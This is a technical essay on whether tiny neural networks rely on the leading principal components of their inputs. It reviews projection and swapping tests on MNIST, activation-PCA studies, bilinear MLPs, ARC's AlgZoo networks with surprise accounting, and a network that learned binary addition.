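So if one component has a ten-thousandth of the variance of another, the maximum speed along it is a hundred times lower. A high-variance component still produces no movement if it is unrelated to the error. This limit on speed applies to plain gradient descent. Adam, a popular alternative, rescales the step for each weight separately and can partly undo this limit.

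Before training, a tiny network's hidden units also respond more strongly to the leading components than to the others. If a unit's starting weights are independent random numbers with equal variance, each component contributes to the variance of the unit's weighted sum in proportion to its own variance, on average. On MNIST, the ten leading components therefore supply about 49% of the variance in a typical hidden unit's sum.

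This head start helps when the label depends on high-variance directions. In the earlier example from Cornacchia and Massoulié, with 300 noisy copies of three hidden signs, a random unit's sum before training typically has a size of about 1, and each hidden sign shifts it by about 0.46. If the inputs varied equally in every direction, a relevant direction would typically shift it by only 0.06.

Cornacchia and Massoulié prove that the width needed in their model does not depend on the number of inputs. It grows in proportion to 2ᴺ, where N is the number of hidden signs, times a factor that depends on how reliably training must succeed. With three signs, 2ᴺ is 8, so a narrow layer might be enough, though the theorem doesn't give the exact factor. The theorem also assumes a polynomial activation function and an artificial form of training, with one step for the first layer and then many for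 the second. In this model the leading components carry the hidden signs, so the theorem doesn't show whether training would lead a network to them rather than to more useful directions with less variance.

A wide network can keep the units that respond to leading components and use others for fine detail, while a network with 16 units may have to turn some of them away from directions they have already learned in order to learn new ones. Baldi and Hornik showed that linear networks have no inferior local minima, though saddle points can slow training. Narrow ReLU networks have no such guarantee, and Kumar found that training was unreliable in networks with fewer than eight units, which suggests that some of them do get stuck.

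Some weights for the lowest components may never change much. In Hacohen and Weinshall's convolutional networks, the weights for many of these components hardly changed during training. On MNIST, 65 pixels are zero in every image, so the slope of the loss with respect to the first-layer weights on those pixels is exactly zero. Those weights keep their random starting values however long training lasts, unless the training method also shrinks all weights.

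## How to test which directions a trained network uses

Three claims about a direction are easy to confuse when we test whether trained tiny networks use the leading components:

1. The data carry information about the label along the direction.
2. A classifier trained on the network's internal activity along the direction can recover the label.
3. The network's output changes when an image's position along the direction changes by an amount that occurs in the data.

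Only the third claim means that the network exploits the direction. Suppose three pixels are each bright in one class of images and dark in the other, apart from independent noise. A network has two hidden units, the first with a nonzero weight only on pixel 1 and the second with a nonzero weight only on pixel 2. The second unit's output weight is zero. The first claim is true of all three pixels. The second claim is true of pixels 1 and 2, because we could train a classifier on either hidden unit. The third claim is true only of pixel 1.

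The condition about amounts that occur in the data keeps us from concluding that the network uses a pixel that never varies. Suppose a pixel is 1 in every image, and a hidden unit has a weight of 2 on it and a bias of −2, so that the two contributions cancel. If we set the pixel to zero, the unit's sum falls by 2 on every image, and the network may stop working even though the pixel can't help to tell one image from another.

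### Projecting the images

One test is to project the training and test images onto the leading components and train a new network on them, as Balestriero and LeCun did with photographs. A high score supports the first claim, but it doesn't show which directions the original network uses, because the new network has different weights.

Researchers who evaluate explanations of image classifiers have the same problem. To test an explanation that ranks pixels by importance, the remove-and-retrain method (ROAR) deletes the top-ranked pixels from every image and trains a new network. A large drop in accuracy counts as evidence for the ranking. But *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) points out that accuracy can stay high even if the ranking is right, because the remaining pixels may carry information that the original network did not use. In the three-pixel example,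 a new network trained without pixel 1 could use pixels 2 and 3.

The alternative is to keep the original network and project only the test images. If μ is the average training image and zⱼ is an image's coordinate along component vⱼ after subtracting μ, the projected image is

μ + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₖvₖ.

Adding μ back avoids the problem with constant pixels. If the network's answers stay the same, it doesn't need the discarded components to classify these images. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) explains that the removed features may have mattered, or the altered images may be unlike the training data. Retraining on the altered images fixes that mismatch, but it then tests a different network from the original.

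In a Northwestern University poster, *Behavior Analysis of Simple MNIST Neural Net*, Soucy ran this test on a 784–10–10 network. The network has 7,960 parameters, close to the tiny range, and classified 90.92% of the MNIST test images correctly. Soucy projected the test images onto the first component, then the first two, and so on. About 40 components were enough to restore accuracy to around 90%. Soucy also added components starting with the smallest, and concluded that the network relies heavily on the largest ones.

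This is direct evidence for the third premise, but it comes from a single network that does no better than logistic regression on the pixels. Similar accuracy before and after projection also doesn't mean the network gives the same answers. If accuracy is 91% before projection and 90% after, the answers could differ on as many as 19% of the images. The reverse-order result is weaker evidence. Removing the leading components removes most of the images' variance, and the network may fail because the resulting images look so unusual.

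Soucy suggests that the network finds the best weighting of principal components. However, the 784 components form a complete set of directions, so every weight vector is a weighting of them. The idea is therefore testable only if it specifies which components get large weights. In Soucy's comparison, one hidden unit had a mix of components similar to that of the average image of a 9, but the other units showed no such match.

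### Comparing weights with components

The overlap between a hidden unit's weight vector w and the top k components is the share of its squared length that lies in their span:

((w·v₁)² + … + (w·vₖ)²) / (w·w).

For a random direction in D dimensions, each component accounts for 1/D of the squared length on average, so the overlap expected by chance is k/D. For 40 of 784 components, this is 5.1%, and the overlap of a single random unit is typically within about one percentage point of that. To measure the overlap for the whole layer, we choose 16 perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same space as the rows of W, compute the overlap of each, and average. The result doesn't depend on how the units mix those directions, and the chance value is still k/D.

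A better baseline than 5.1% is the overlap in an identical network trained on shuffled labels. Gradient descent tends to move weights towards high-variance directions even if the labels are random, so an overlap well above 5.1% doesn't prove that the network learned to use the leading components. In the face networks of Park and colleagues, high overlap was a sign of poor training.

A low overlap can also mislead, because weights on pixels that never vary receive no gradient and can keep their random starting values. In the MNIST training set, 67 pixels are zero in every image. Their weights make up about 8.5% of the total initial squared length but don't affect the network's output on any training image.

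The low-variance components cause a larger version of the same problem. On MNIST, the last 630 components together hold only 5% of the variance, and training may hardly change the weights along many of them. Suppose a unit starts with random weights of squared length 1, and training adds a vector of squared length 1 that lies entirely within the top 40 components. On average the new squared length is 2, of which 1.051 lies within the top 40, so the overlap is only about 53%, although everything the unit learned lies along those components. We can avoid this by saving the initial weights and computing the overlap for the change in weights instead of the final weights.

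Another option is to take the variance of the data into account. The variance of a unit's weighted sum is

λ₁(w·v₁)² + λ₂(w·v₂)² + …,

and we can calculate what share of it comes from the top 40 components. The frozen weights no longer count, because those pixels have no variance. But the chance value is now much higher. The top 40 components hold about four-fifths of the pixel variance, so an untrained unit would score about 5% on the first measure and roughly 80% on the second.

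Neither measure is enough to establish the third claim. A unit's sum may vary mostly because of noise that another unit cancels, or the later layers may give the unit no weight.

### Whitening and changing one direction

Whitening divides each coordinate zⱼ by its standard deviation, √λⱼ, so that every component has variance 1. A network can undo this by multiplying its first-layer weight for component j by √λⱼ. The same functions are therefore available before and after whitening, and any difference between networks trained on the two versions must come from training. (On MNIST, we first have to drop the components with zero variance, since we can't divide by zero.)

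Retraining the network on whitened images can show whether training favours certain directions because they have high variance. If the retrained network learns the same directions as the original, variance was not the reason. If its accuracy is lower, the original variances probably helped, perhaps because whitening makes noise in the low-variance components as prominent as everything else. But the test compares two training runs, so it can't show whether the original network's output depends on a given direction.

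To test whether a trained network uses a direction vⱼ, we can keep the network fixed and change an image along that direction alone. Moving an image x to x + tvⱼ changes an output f by about t(∇f(x)·vⱼ) when t is small. Using the same t for every component exaggerates the importance of low-variance ones, because few real images differ that much along them. Setting t to √λⱼ, where λⱼ is the variance of the data along vⱼ, makes each change one standard deviation. Alternatively, we can replace the image's coordinate along vⱼ with that of another image, which guarantees that the value occurs in the data.

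Swapped images can still look odd because principal components are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. A coordinate that is normal in a picture of a 7 may not fit the rest of a picture of a 3. Changing one direction at a time can also miss directions the network uses. If a network outputs yes whenever either of two coordinates is high, and both are high, lowering one has no effect. We should therefore also swap coordinates in groups.

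### Components of the activations

Several papers report that networks need only a few principal components, but many of them mean components of the activations, which are the outputs of a layer's units. Researchers find these components by running many images through a network, recording a layer's outputs and computing the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix. Each eigenvector is a direction in the space of that layer's outputs, not in pixel space.

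In February 2026, Yadav, in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, reported such a result for three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Yadav projected the outputs of the second-to-last layer onto their leading components and passed them to the network's own final layer. This table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

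| Network | Original accuracy | Components for 95% of activation variance | Change with those components | Change with nine | Change with eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 86.84% | 16 | −0.04 | −0.15 | −2.79 |
| ResNet34 | 85.90% | 14 | −0.06 | −0.02 | −2.08 |
| DenseNet121 | 88.37% | 15 | +0.02 | +0.03 | −3.24 |

This tests the third claim, because the rest of the network stays the same. It shows that the final layer needs only the leading activation components to keep its accuracy. Yadav suggests that DenseNet121's improvement of 0.02 percentage points may come from removing noise, but the improvement amounts to only two images out of 10,000.

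The drop from nine components to eight suggests a simpler explanation for the small numbers, which is that the final layer's predictions depend on at most nine directions when there are ten classes. Yadav's result also shows that these directions lie almost entirely within the leading activation components. This is to be expected of activations but not of pixels, because training moves the activations of different classes apart and so creates variance along the directions that distinguish them, whereas the variance of the pixels is fixed before training starts.

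In *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023) followed this change through the layers of a ResNet-18 that classified CIFAR-10 with 92.5% accuracy. After each of its eight blocks of layers, they projected the activations onto their leading principal components and trained three simple classifiers on them: nearest neighbours, the nearest class average, and a linear support vector machine. After blocks 6 to 8, the classifiers reached 90% of the network's own accuracy with only two or three components. Harley and colleagues attribute this to neural collapse, in which the activations for each class cluster tightly around their average. Two dimensions can be enough to separate ten such clusters.

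In the first half of the network, nearest-neighbour accuracy peaked at about 100 components and then fell, while the support vector machine kept improving with more components. The low-variance components there evidently carry information about the label. But all three classifiers were trained separately, so these results establish only the second claim. The network's later layers may use the same information differently or not at all.

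In *Principal Component Networks*, Waleffe and Rekatsinas (2020) trained a network with 450 hidden sigmoid units to 98% accuracy on MNIST and found that just over 40 components of its hidden activations had a variance above 0.1. This result is especially easy to misread because Soucy's network also needed about 40 components, but those were directions in pixel space. An activation component is a weighted sum of up to 450 hidden outputs, each a nonlinear function of a different weighted sum of the pixels, so even one component could depend on 450 directions in pixel space.

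### A simplified network that fails on new inputs

A projection can preserve a network's answers on familiar inputs but change them on others. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small Transformers, which are networks that process sequences. At each position in a sequence, a Transformer's attention layer computes two lists of numbers, a query and a key. To set how much an earlier position contributes to the current one, the layer multiplies the current position's query by the earlier position's key, number by number, and adds up the products. A softmax turns these sums into weights that add up to 1.

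Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer Transformers on 200,000 sequences of brackets, such as ([]){}, to predict the closing brackets. Every opening bracket has a closing bracket of the same type, and pairs can lie inside other pairs. The sequences drew on 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten levels deep. Friedman and colleagues scored the models on closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening brackets. Each layer had one attention head, and each query and key was a vector of 32 numbers.

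Some test sequences had a familiar structure, meaning that the order of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training but with different bracket types. For example, ([]) and {()} have the same structure. Other sequences had new structures or deeper nesting. The trained networks' accuracy was perfect on familiar structures, nearly perfect on new ones and about 75% on deeper nesting.

On inspection, the networks' first layer seems to calculate the nesting depth at each position, and the second seems to use that depth to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. To simplify the second layer, Friedman and colleagues collected its keys and queries on 1,000 training sequences and found the directions along which they were largest overall. They then projected all keys and queries onto the first few of these and left the rest of the network unchanged.

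With only four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified network matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on familiar structures. On new structures, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, which were still almost perfect. The familiar sequences were all short, but one set of new structures was limited to 32 symbols, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. Clustering the keys and queries and replacing each with the centre of its cluster gave the same pattern.

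The errors suggest that the simplified networks lost some information about a position's exact depth. They still represented whether the depth was odd or even, which was a prominent feature of the keys and queries. Matching brackets always have an even number of symbols between them, and on new structures the simplified networks often attended to a position an even number of steps from the correct one. With eight dimensions, the simplified network still did poorly on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled correctly. Training sequences never went deeper than ten, so directions that distinguish greater depths may have had little influence on which dimensions the projection kept.

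In another simplification, Friedman and colleagues replaced the attention weights with 1 at the highest-scoring position and 0 elsewhere. This matched the original well on both familiar and new structures, but it erred in the opposite direction on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate than the original. A simplified proxy can therefore overestimate or underestimate how well a network handles new inputs.

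They also trained four-layer networks to predict the next character in Java code and simplified one set of keys and queries at a time. The simplified networks' predictions matched the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which were not in the training data. The match was worst for words that had appeared earlier in the same function. Cutting one set from 64 dimensions to 16 left only 75% of these predictions unchanged in Java and as few as 61% in another language. The match was not clearly worse for more deeply nested Java code, perhaps because the surrounding code often shows which bracket is right. In SCAN, a dataset of simple written instructions, the match was slightly worse for longer sequences and no worse for a new verb.

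These experiments concern activations, so they don't show which pixels matter on MNIST. But the same problem can affect any test that projects the inputs. A digit network might rely on the leading pixel components for typical test images and on later components for unusual ones. If so, keeping only 40 components would preserve its accuracy on MNIST but not its answers on, for example, slanted or off-centre digits.

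### Reading directions from the weights

The tests so far depend on a sample of inputs. For one family of networks, we can find the most important directions from the weights alone. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied bilinear layers, which have no ReLU or other activation function. Each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of the input and multiplies them, giving (w·x)(v·x). An output is a weighted sum of these products, so we can write it as xᵀQx for a symmetric matrix Q. If Q has eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … of length 1 and eigenvalues q₁, q₂, …, the output equals

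q₁(u₁·x)² + q₂(u₂·x)² + ….

This rewrites the layer exactly, and keeping only the terms with the largest eigenvalues gives the best approximation for that number of directions. For example, a unit with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) computes (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂². The eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with eigenvalues 1 and −1. Neither of the unit's weight vectors is an eigenvector, so looking at them separately would not reveal these directions.

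For MNIST, Pearce and colleagues used a linear layer that turned the 784 pixels into 512 numbers, followed by a bilinear layer with 512 units and ten outputs. The network reached about 98% accuracy. Each digit had its own matrix Q, and only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. For the digit 5, the two most important positive eigenvectors responded to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two to the bottom of the digit. The top eigenvectors were similar across training runs, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9 (identical directions would score 1).

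In another test, the right answer was known in advance because the label recorded whether an image closely resembled a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. The trained network had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector closely resembled the target picture. This shows that the method can recover a simple rule without using any images.

Even if the network uses only five eigenvectors for each of the ten digits, it could depend on 50 directions in total. These eigenvectors may also differ from the principal components, because calculating them doesn't involve the covariance matrix. We would have to compare the two sets of directions separately.

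In MNIST networks trained without added noise, the top eigenvectors picked out certain pixels near the edge of the image. Pearce and colleagues built patterns from these eigenvectors and added them to test images, changing only edge pixels active in fewer than 1% of images. The patterns reduced accuracy more than randomly rearranged versions did. So the network's output depended on pixels with very little variance, but those pixels can't have made much difference to the output on most ordinary test images. To measure how much an eigenvector matters on real data, we also need to know how much (uᵢ·x)² varies across images.

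LeCun et al.'s quadratic classifier has nearly the same form as the bilinear network, but it uses 40 fixed principal components as its directions. The bilinear network learns its directions and scores a little over a percentage point higher. The training methods also differ, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the directions. Training both with the same method would be a useful comparison.

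### A protocol for the 784–16–10 network

The 784–16–10 network has ReLU units, so the eigenvector method doesn't apply to it. We can combine the other tests as follows:

1. Train ten networks from different random starts and save their initial weights. Compute the principal components from the training images, and fix k at 40 before looking at any results. (With a large enough k, every network passes.)
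2. As a check on the code, project the test images onto the space that the rows of W span. Apart from rounding, every output must stay the same.
3. Project the test images onto the 40 leading components. Record the accuracy and how often each network gives the same answer as before.
4. Give each test image the other 744 coordinates of a random image that shows a different digit. Then do the reverse, replacing the 40 leading coordinates and keeping the rest.
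5. Swap coordinates singly and in smaller groups to find out which ones matter.
6. Measure the overlap of the change in the weights, and repeat all the tests on untrained networks and on networks trained with shuffled labels.
7. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on shifted, slanted and rotated digits.
8. Train new networks on projected images and on whitened images.

Steps 3 to 5 and step 7 test the third premise most directly. The results would support it if projection lowers accuracy by less than about one percentage point and leaves nearly all answers unchanged, and if swapping the 744 later coordinates changes few answers. Swapping the 40 leading coordinates should usually change the answer to the digit in the other image. The controls in step 6 matter because the projection also keeps about four-fifths of the variance in an untrained network's hidden sums, so an untrained network may also often give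 the same answers after projection.

The premise would be false for k = 40 if swapping the later coordinates changed many answers. Even if overall accuracy changes little, the network might still use later components for a few distinctions, such as telling 4s from 9s, so we should also record the results for each pair of digits. If the networks pass on ordinary test images but fail on slanted ones, the premise holds only for images like those in MNIST.

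Comparing these results with the retrained networks separates the second premise from the third:

| New network trained on 40 components | Original network with later coordinates swapped | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy as high as with all pixels | Few answers change | The leading components are sufficient, and the original network relies on them |
| Accuracy as high as with all pixels | Many answers change | The leading components are sufficient, but the original network also uses others |
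| Clearly lower accuracy | Many answers change | The leading components are not sufficient for this kind of network, and the original uses others |

The remaining combination is that the original network keeps its accuracy on projected images but a newly trained network scores much lower on them. This would point to a failure of training, because the new training run would have failed to find weights as good as the original network's.

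## Small networks that succeed where the data have no leading components

Some tiny networks succeed on data that have no leading components. They include several networks in the Alignment Research Center's AlgZoo collection and a network that learned to add binary numbers. A network trained on MNIST could rely on leading components, because MNIST has them, but the other networks' success is evidence that tiny networks in general don't reach high accuracy this way.

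### Finding the second-largest number

The AlgZoo networks that ARC has studied for the longest time take a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. For the sequence 0.5, 1.2, −0.3, the correct answer is position 1. The numbers are independent Gaussians with variance 1, so the inputs have the same variance in every direction.

With ten numbers, the label depends on nine of the ten directions, because adding the same amount to all ten never changes the answer but a shift along any other direction can. Keeping five of the ten numbers is as valid a choice of five "leading" components as any other. A rule that uses only those five can be right at most 60% of the time, because half the time the second-largest number is among the discarded five, and the rule then has only a one-in-five chance of guessing its position.

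A linear classifier that treats all positions alike is no help either. It can pick only the largest number or the smallest.

The networks are recurrent, so they read one number per step and carry a hidden state, a list of d numbers, from each step to the next. The state h starts at zero. When the network reads a number x, the state becomes

ReLU(Ah + bx),

where A is a d-by-d matrix of recurrent weights and b holds d input weights. After the last of n numbers, another matrix C turns the state into n scores, and the position with the highest score is the answer. There are no biases, so the network has d² + d + nd parameters. ARC's case studies cover three sizes, and for each one ARC also built a network by hand:

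| Hidden units | Sequence length | Parameters | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of hand-built network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | over 99.99% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 hidden units |

None of these networks has fewer hidden units than input numbers, so the architecture doesn't force them to project the input onto fewer directions.

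### The 10-parameter network, step by step

With two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. The label depends on a single direction, x₁ − x₂.

Multiplying all of a hidden unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change the network's output, because ReLU(ca) = c·ReLU(a) for positive c. ARC used this to rescale the two hidden units so that one, the plus unit, has an input weight of +1 and the other, the minus unit, has an input weight of −1. The recurrent matrix then has the rows (−p, q) and (r, −s), where p and s are between 0 and 1 and q and r are at least 1. The output weights make the plus unit raise the score of position 1 and lower that of position 2, and the minus unit does the reverse.

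If x₁ is positive, the plus unit holds x₁ after the first step and the minus unit holds zero. After the second step, they hold

plus unit: ReLU(x₂ − px₁), minus unit: ReLU(rx₁ − x₂).

If x₁ is negative, the minus unit holds −x₁ after the first step, and the same calculation gives ReLU(x₂ − qx₁) and ReLU(sx₁ − x₂). This divides the plane of possible inputs into six regions, and in each of them the difference between the two scores is a linear function of the inputs:

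| x₁ | x₂ | Active units | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above rx₁ | Plus | Position 1, always correct |
| Positive | Between px₁ and rx₁ | Both | Depends on the exact weights |
| Positive | Below px₁ | Minus | Position 2, always correct |
| Negative | Above sx₁ | Plus | Position 1, always correct |
| Negative | Between qx₁ and sx₁ | Both | Depends on the exact weights |
| Negative | Below qx₁ | Minus | Position 2, always correct |

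For example, if x₁ is positive and x₂ is greater than rx₁, then x₂ is also greater than x₁ because r is at least 1, so position 1 holds the smaller number.

Where both units are active, position 2's score minus position 1's has the form a₁x₁ − a₂x₂, with both coefficients positive. The network's answer switches at the line x₂ = (a₁/a₂)x₁, but it should switch at x₂ = x₁. In the trained network, a₁ and a₂ agree to within about 1 part in 2,048 in both regions.

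We can calculate the error rate without running the network. A line whose slope differs from 1 by 1/2,048 makes an angle of about 1/4,096 radians with the line x₂ = x₁. The network errs in two wedges of this size, one for positive x₁ and one for negative, with a combined angle of 1/2,048. Because x₁ and x₂ are independent Gaussians of equal variance, the point (x₁, x₂) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the probability that it lands in a wedge is the wedge's angle divided by 2π. The error rate is therefore about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the rate ARC measured.

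The same analysis shows that setting p, q, r and s to 1 makes the network perfect, because the two troublesome regions disappear. With these values, for the inputs 0.5 and −1, the plus unit goes from 0.5 to 0 and the minus unit from 0 to 1.5, so position 2 correctly gets the higher score.

### What counts as an explanation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) treats a calculation like this as an explanation of the network's accuracy. It calls the result a mechanistic estimate, meaning one deduced from the network's structure instead of from a sample of its answers. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a function of n bits. Suppose n is 20, which gives 1,048,576 possible inputs. A rough argument suggests that the function's average output is 0, but it returns 1 on all of the hundred inputs we check. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate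 would be 100/1,048,576, because nothing in the argument connects the inputs we checked with the rest. It could rise to 1 only if we found a reason in the function's structure to expect 1 on the other inputs too.

This standard doesn't require humans to understand the explanation. ARC expects an explanation of a large network to be as long as the network and possibly as unreadable, and wants an algorithm to turn it into estimates. The explanation must also help answer more than one question about the network, since otherwise the correct accuracy alone would count as an explanation.

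One of ARC's two ways of scoring a mechanistic estimate is to compare its squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. For the 10-parameter network, a handful of operations gave an estimate that would have taken tens of thousands of sampled inputs to match. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling, given suitable advice about the network's structure.

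The other score, surprise accounting, measures how much coincidence an explanation leaves. An event with a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of happening counts as k bits of surprise. The total is the surprise in the facts that the explanation relies on, plus the surprise that remains once we accept them.

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* works through a logic circuit with eight true-or-false inputs that outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, each "true" is as surprising as a coin toss coming up heads, which is 1 bit, for a total of 256 bits. Noting that the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs, adds 1 bit of explanation and lowers the remaining surprise to about 106 bits, for a total of about 107. The full explanation is that the two halves of the circuit always give opposite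 answers, so one of them is always "true". It takes 15 bits for the pattern of NOT gates, 7 for the pattern of AND and OR gates, and 1 for the last gate, for a total of 23 bits with no surprise remaining.

For the 10-parameter network, ARC counts as follows:

| Fact checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
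| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions with one active unit | 4 |
| Agreement to 1 part in 2¹¹ in each of the two regions with both units active | 22 |
| Surprise left after the explanation | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

Removing a repeated check would lower the count slightly, to about 36. In a region with one active unit, the ratio of the two coefficients is p, q, r or s, so comparing the coefficients repeats the check on the recurrent weights.

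ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select its weights. Nobody has measured that number for this network. ARC thinks 40 bits is plausible because training probably had to push the coefficients in the two middle regions close together.

### Thirty-two parameters, then 432

Checking every linear region becomes infeasible as sequences get longer, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The bits of surprise would soon exceed the bits needed to store the weights, which is the most training could have selected.

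For the network with 32 parameters, ARC shortened the work by using approximate symmetries in the weights. This produced two estimates of the accuracy, which differ in how many symmetries they use and how much computation they need. Both are roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure of this than it is for the smaller one.

In the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for groups of hidden units with simple weights. Units 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the others. Writing u₂ and u₄ for their current values, the next values after reading x are approximately

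unit 2: ReLU(u₂ + u₄), unit 4: ReLU(x − u₂ − u₄).

Together they keep track of the largest number so far. Unit 2 takes over the previous maximum, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the new number exceeds it, if any. For the sequence 0.5, 1.2, −0.3, 2.0, they go through these values:

| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| −0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
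| 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

The state starts at zero, so the sum is really the maximum of zero and the numbers so far.

Three more units build on these two. Unit 7 becomes approximately ReLU(u₂ + u₄ − x), the gap between the largest number so far and the newest one, x. Unit 6 becomes ReLU(u₂ − x). Because u₂ is one step behind, this is the same gap with the number just before x left out of the maximum. Unit 1 becomes ReLU(u₂ + u₄ + u₆ − u₇ − x), which leaves out the number two places before x instead.

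Such leave-one-out maxima are useful for this task because the maximum changes only when the largest number is left out, and it then equals the second-largest. ARC's hand-built network uses 22 hidden units to compute all ten leave-one-out maxima and reaches 99% accuracy.

The hand-built network shows that this method works, but it doesn't explain the trained one. It has 22 hidden units and 726 parameters, while the trained network has only 16 units, most of which ARC could not match to units in the hand-built network. The trained network may therefore use a more compact method or a mixture of methods. Eleven of its units remain unexplained, and most of them have many strong connections. The formulas for the five explained units are approximate, and the errors grow for units that depend on several others.

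ARC has no good estimate of this network's accuracy from its weights, and has challenged other researchers to produce one that matches sampling. Sampling is hard to beat here because one run of the network takes only about 2,900 multiplications. Running it 10,000 times takes about 29 million, which is very little for a modern computer, and gives the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. Since a single estimate could be close by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the estimate's squared error over many noisy copies of the network.

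### Progress on the challenge

Readers have made some progress in comments on ARC's post. One found that the combined effect of units 1, 6, 7 and 8 on the next state is close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounts for about 99% of the variation, but 95% in some subsets of the data.

Another reader, Keane, set all the inputs except the two largest to zero, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%. Its errors on ordinary sequences therefore probably come from interference by the smaller numbers. Switching off almost any unit lowered accuracy dramatically, so the eleven unexplained units do contribute to the network's performance.

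Keane also found that the set of active units becomes fairly predictable after a large input. Once we know which units are active, several steps combine into a single linear map from an earlier hidden state to the final scores. Three directions account for 94–98% of the variation in the scores when the largest number comes before the second-largest, and one direction accounts for 87–93% when the order is reversed. The hidden state therefore has low-dimensional structure, but the network still has to compute that state from ten equally variable inputs, and a projection of the inputs would not replace that computation.

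These findings come mostly from running the network and observing its units. Another commenter asked Keane to estimate accuracy from them, and pointed out that this would mean deducing the correlations from the weights. In reply, Keane described further analysis of the linear maps but gave no estimate.

ARC has had more success with wide networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tracked the means, covariances and higher-order statistics of the activations from layer to layer. For networks 256 units wide, their best methods were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when there were four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

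The networks with four hidden layers have 327,680 weights, more than 700 times as many as the trained network in ARC's challenge, so the number of parameters is not the main obstacle. In a wide random network, many small independent contributions add up to a nearly Gaussian distribution, which a few statistics describe well. Training makes the weights depend on one another, and having only 16 units reduces the averaging. Wu and colleagues list narrow and trained networks as open problems, and suggest that estimates for trained networks may need a record of how training shaped the weights.

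ARC is now running a contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve the estimates for random networks. AIcrowd calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". The current phase uses networks with 16 layers of 1,024 units each and accepts entries until 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. A winning entry would meet the challenge for the 432-parameter network only if it also worked on narrow, trained networks.

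### Adding binary numbers

We can say much more about how another network of similar size solves its task. In *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition*, the author trained networks to add two 8-bit numbers. The 16 input bits are coded as −1 and +1, and the eight outputs are the bits of the sum, which wraps around at 256, so 75 + 214 gives 33 instead of 289. If all pairs of numbers are equally likely, the 16 inputs are independent and have equal variance, so again there are no leading components.

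The smallest network that learned the task perfectly has layers of 12, 10 and 8 units, with 204 + 130 + 88 = 422 parameters. It succeeded from only some random initializations. The author reports perfect accuracy on "all 32,385 possible input combinations", but there are 65,536 ordered pairs of 8-bit numbers, so the check probably did not cover all of them.

The first layer has 12 units for 16 inputs, so it must project its input to at most 12 dimensions. Keeping 12 of the input bits would work poorly because, for instance, without the lowest bit of one number, the lowest bit of the sum can't be predicted better than chance. Many first-layer units had weights that doubled from one bit to the next, with matching weights for the corresponding bits of the two numbers. The author had expected the network to imitate an electronic adder, with logic gates that pass a carry from each bit to the next.

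A weighted sum of this kind turns bits into an ordinary number, much as a digital-to-analogue converter turns them into a voltage, and adds the two numbers at the same time. For example, if the bits are 0 and 1 and have the weights 1, 2, 4 and so on, then 3 (bits 1, 1, 0 from the lowest up) contributes 1 + 2 and 5 (bits 1, 0, 1) contributes 1 + 4, for a total of 8. This total already includes any carrying, so no separate step is needed.

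The remaining task is to turn the total back into bits. As the total increases in steps of 1, its lowest bit repeats every 2 steps and each higher bit has twice the period of the one below it, so each output bit is a square wave. The first layer's activation function, which the author designed for binary logic, resembles one period of a flattened sine wave. It turns the weighted sums into smooth waves of different periods. The later layers combine these waves, and their tanh functions flatten the peaks and troughs towards +1 and −1.

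The activation function probably made this solution much easier to find. When the author replaced it with an ordinary sine, the network learned nearly the same method, with weights that were fractions of π. During training, the author also rounded weights that were close to simple values such as 0.5 and 0.25, which made the pattern easier to see but may also have made it tidier. Even so, the doubling weights and the waves are good evidence of how the network adds. They don't meet ARC's standard for an explanation, because the author didn't use them to calculate the accuracy.

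### Short rules and symmetries

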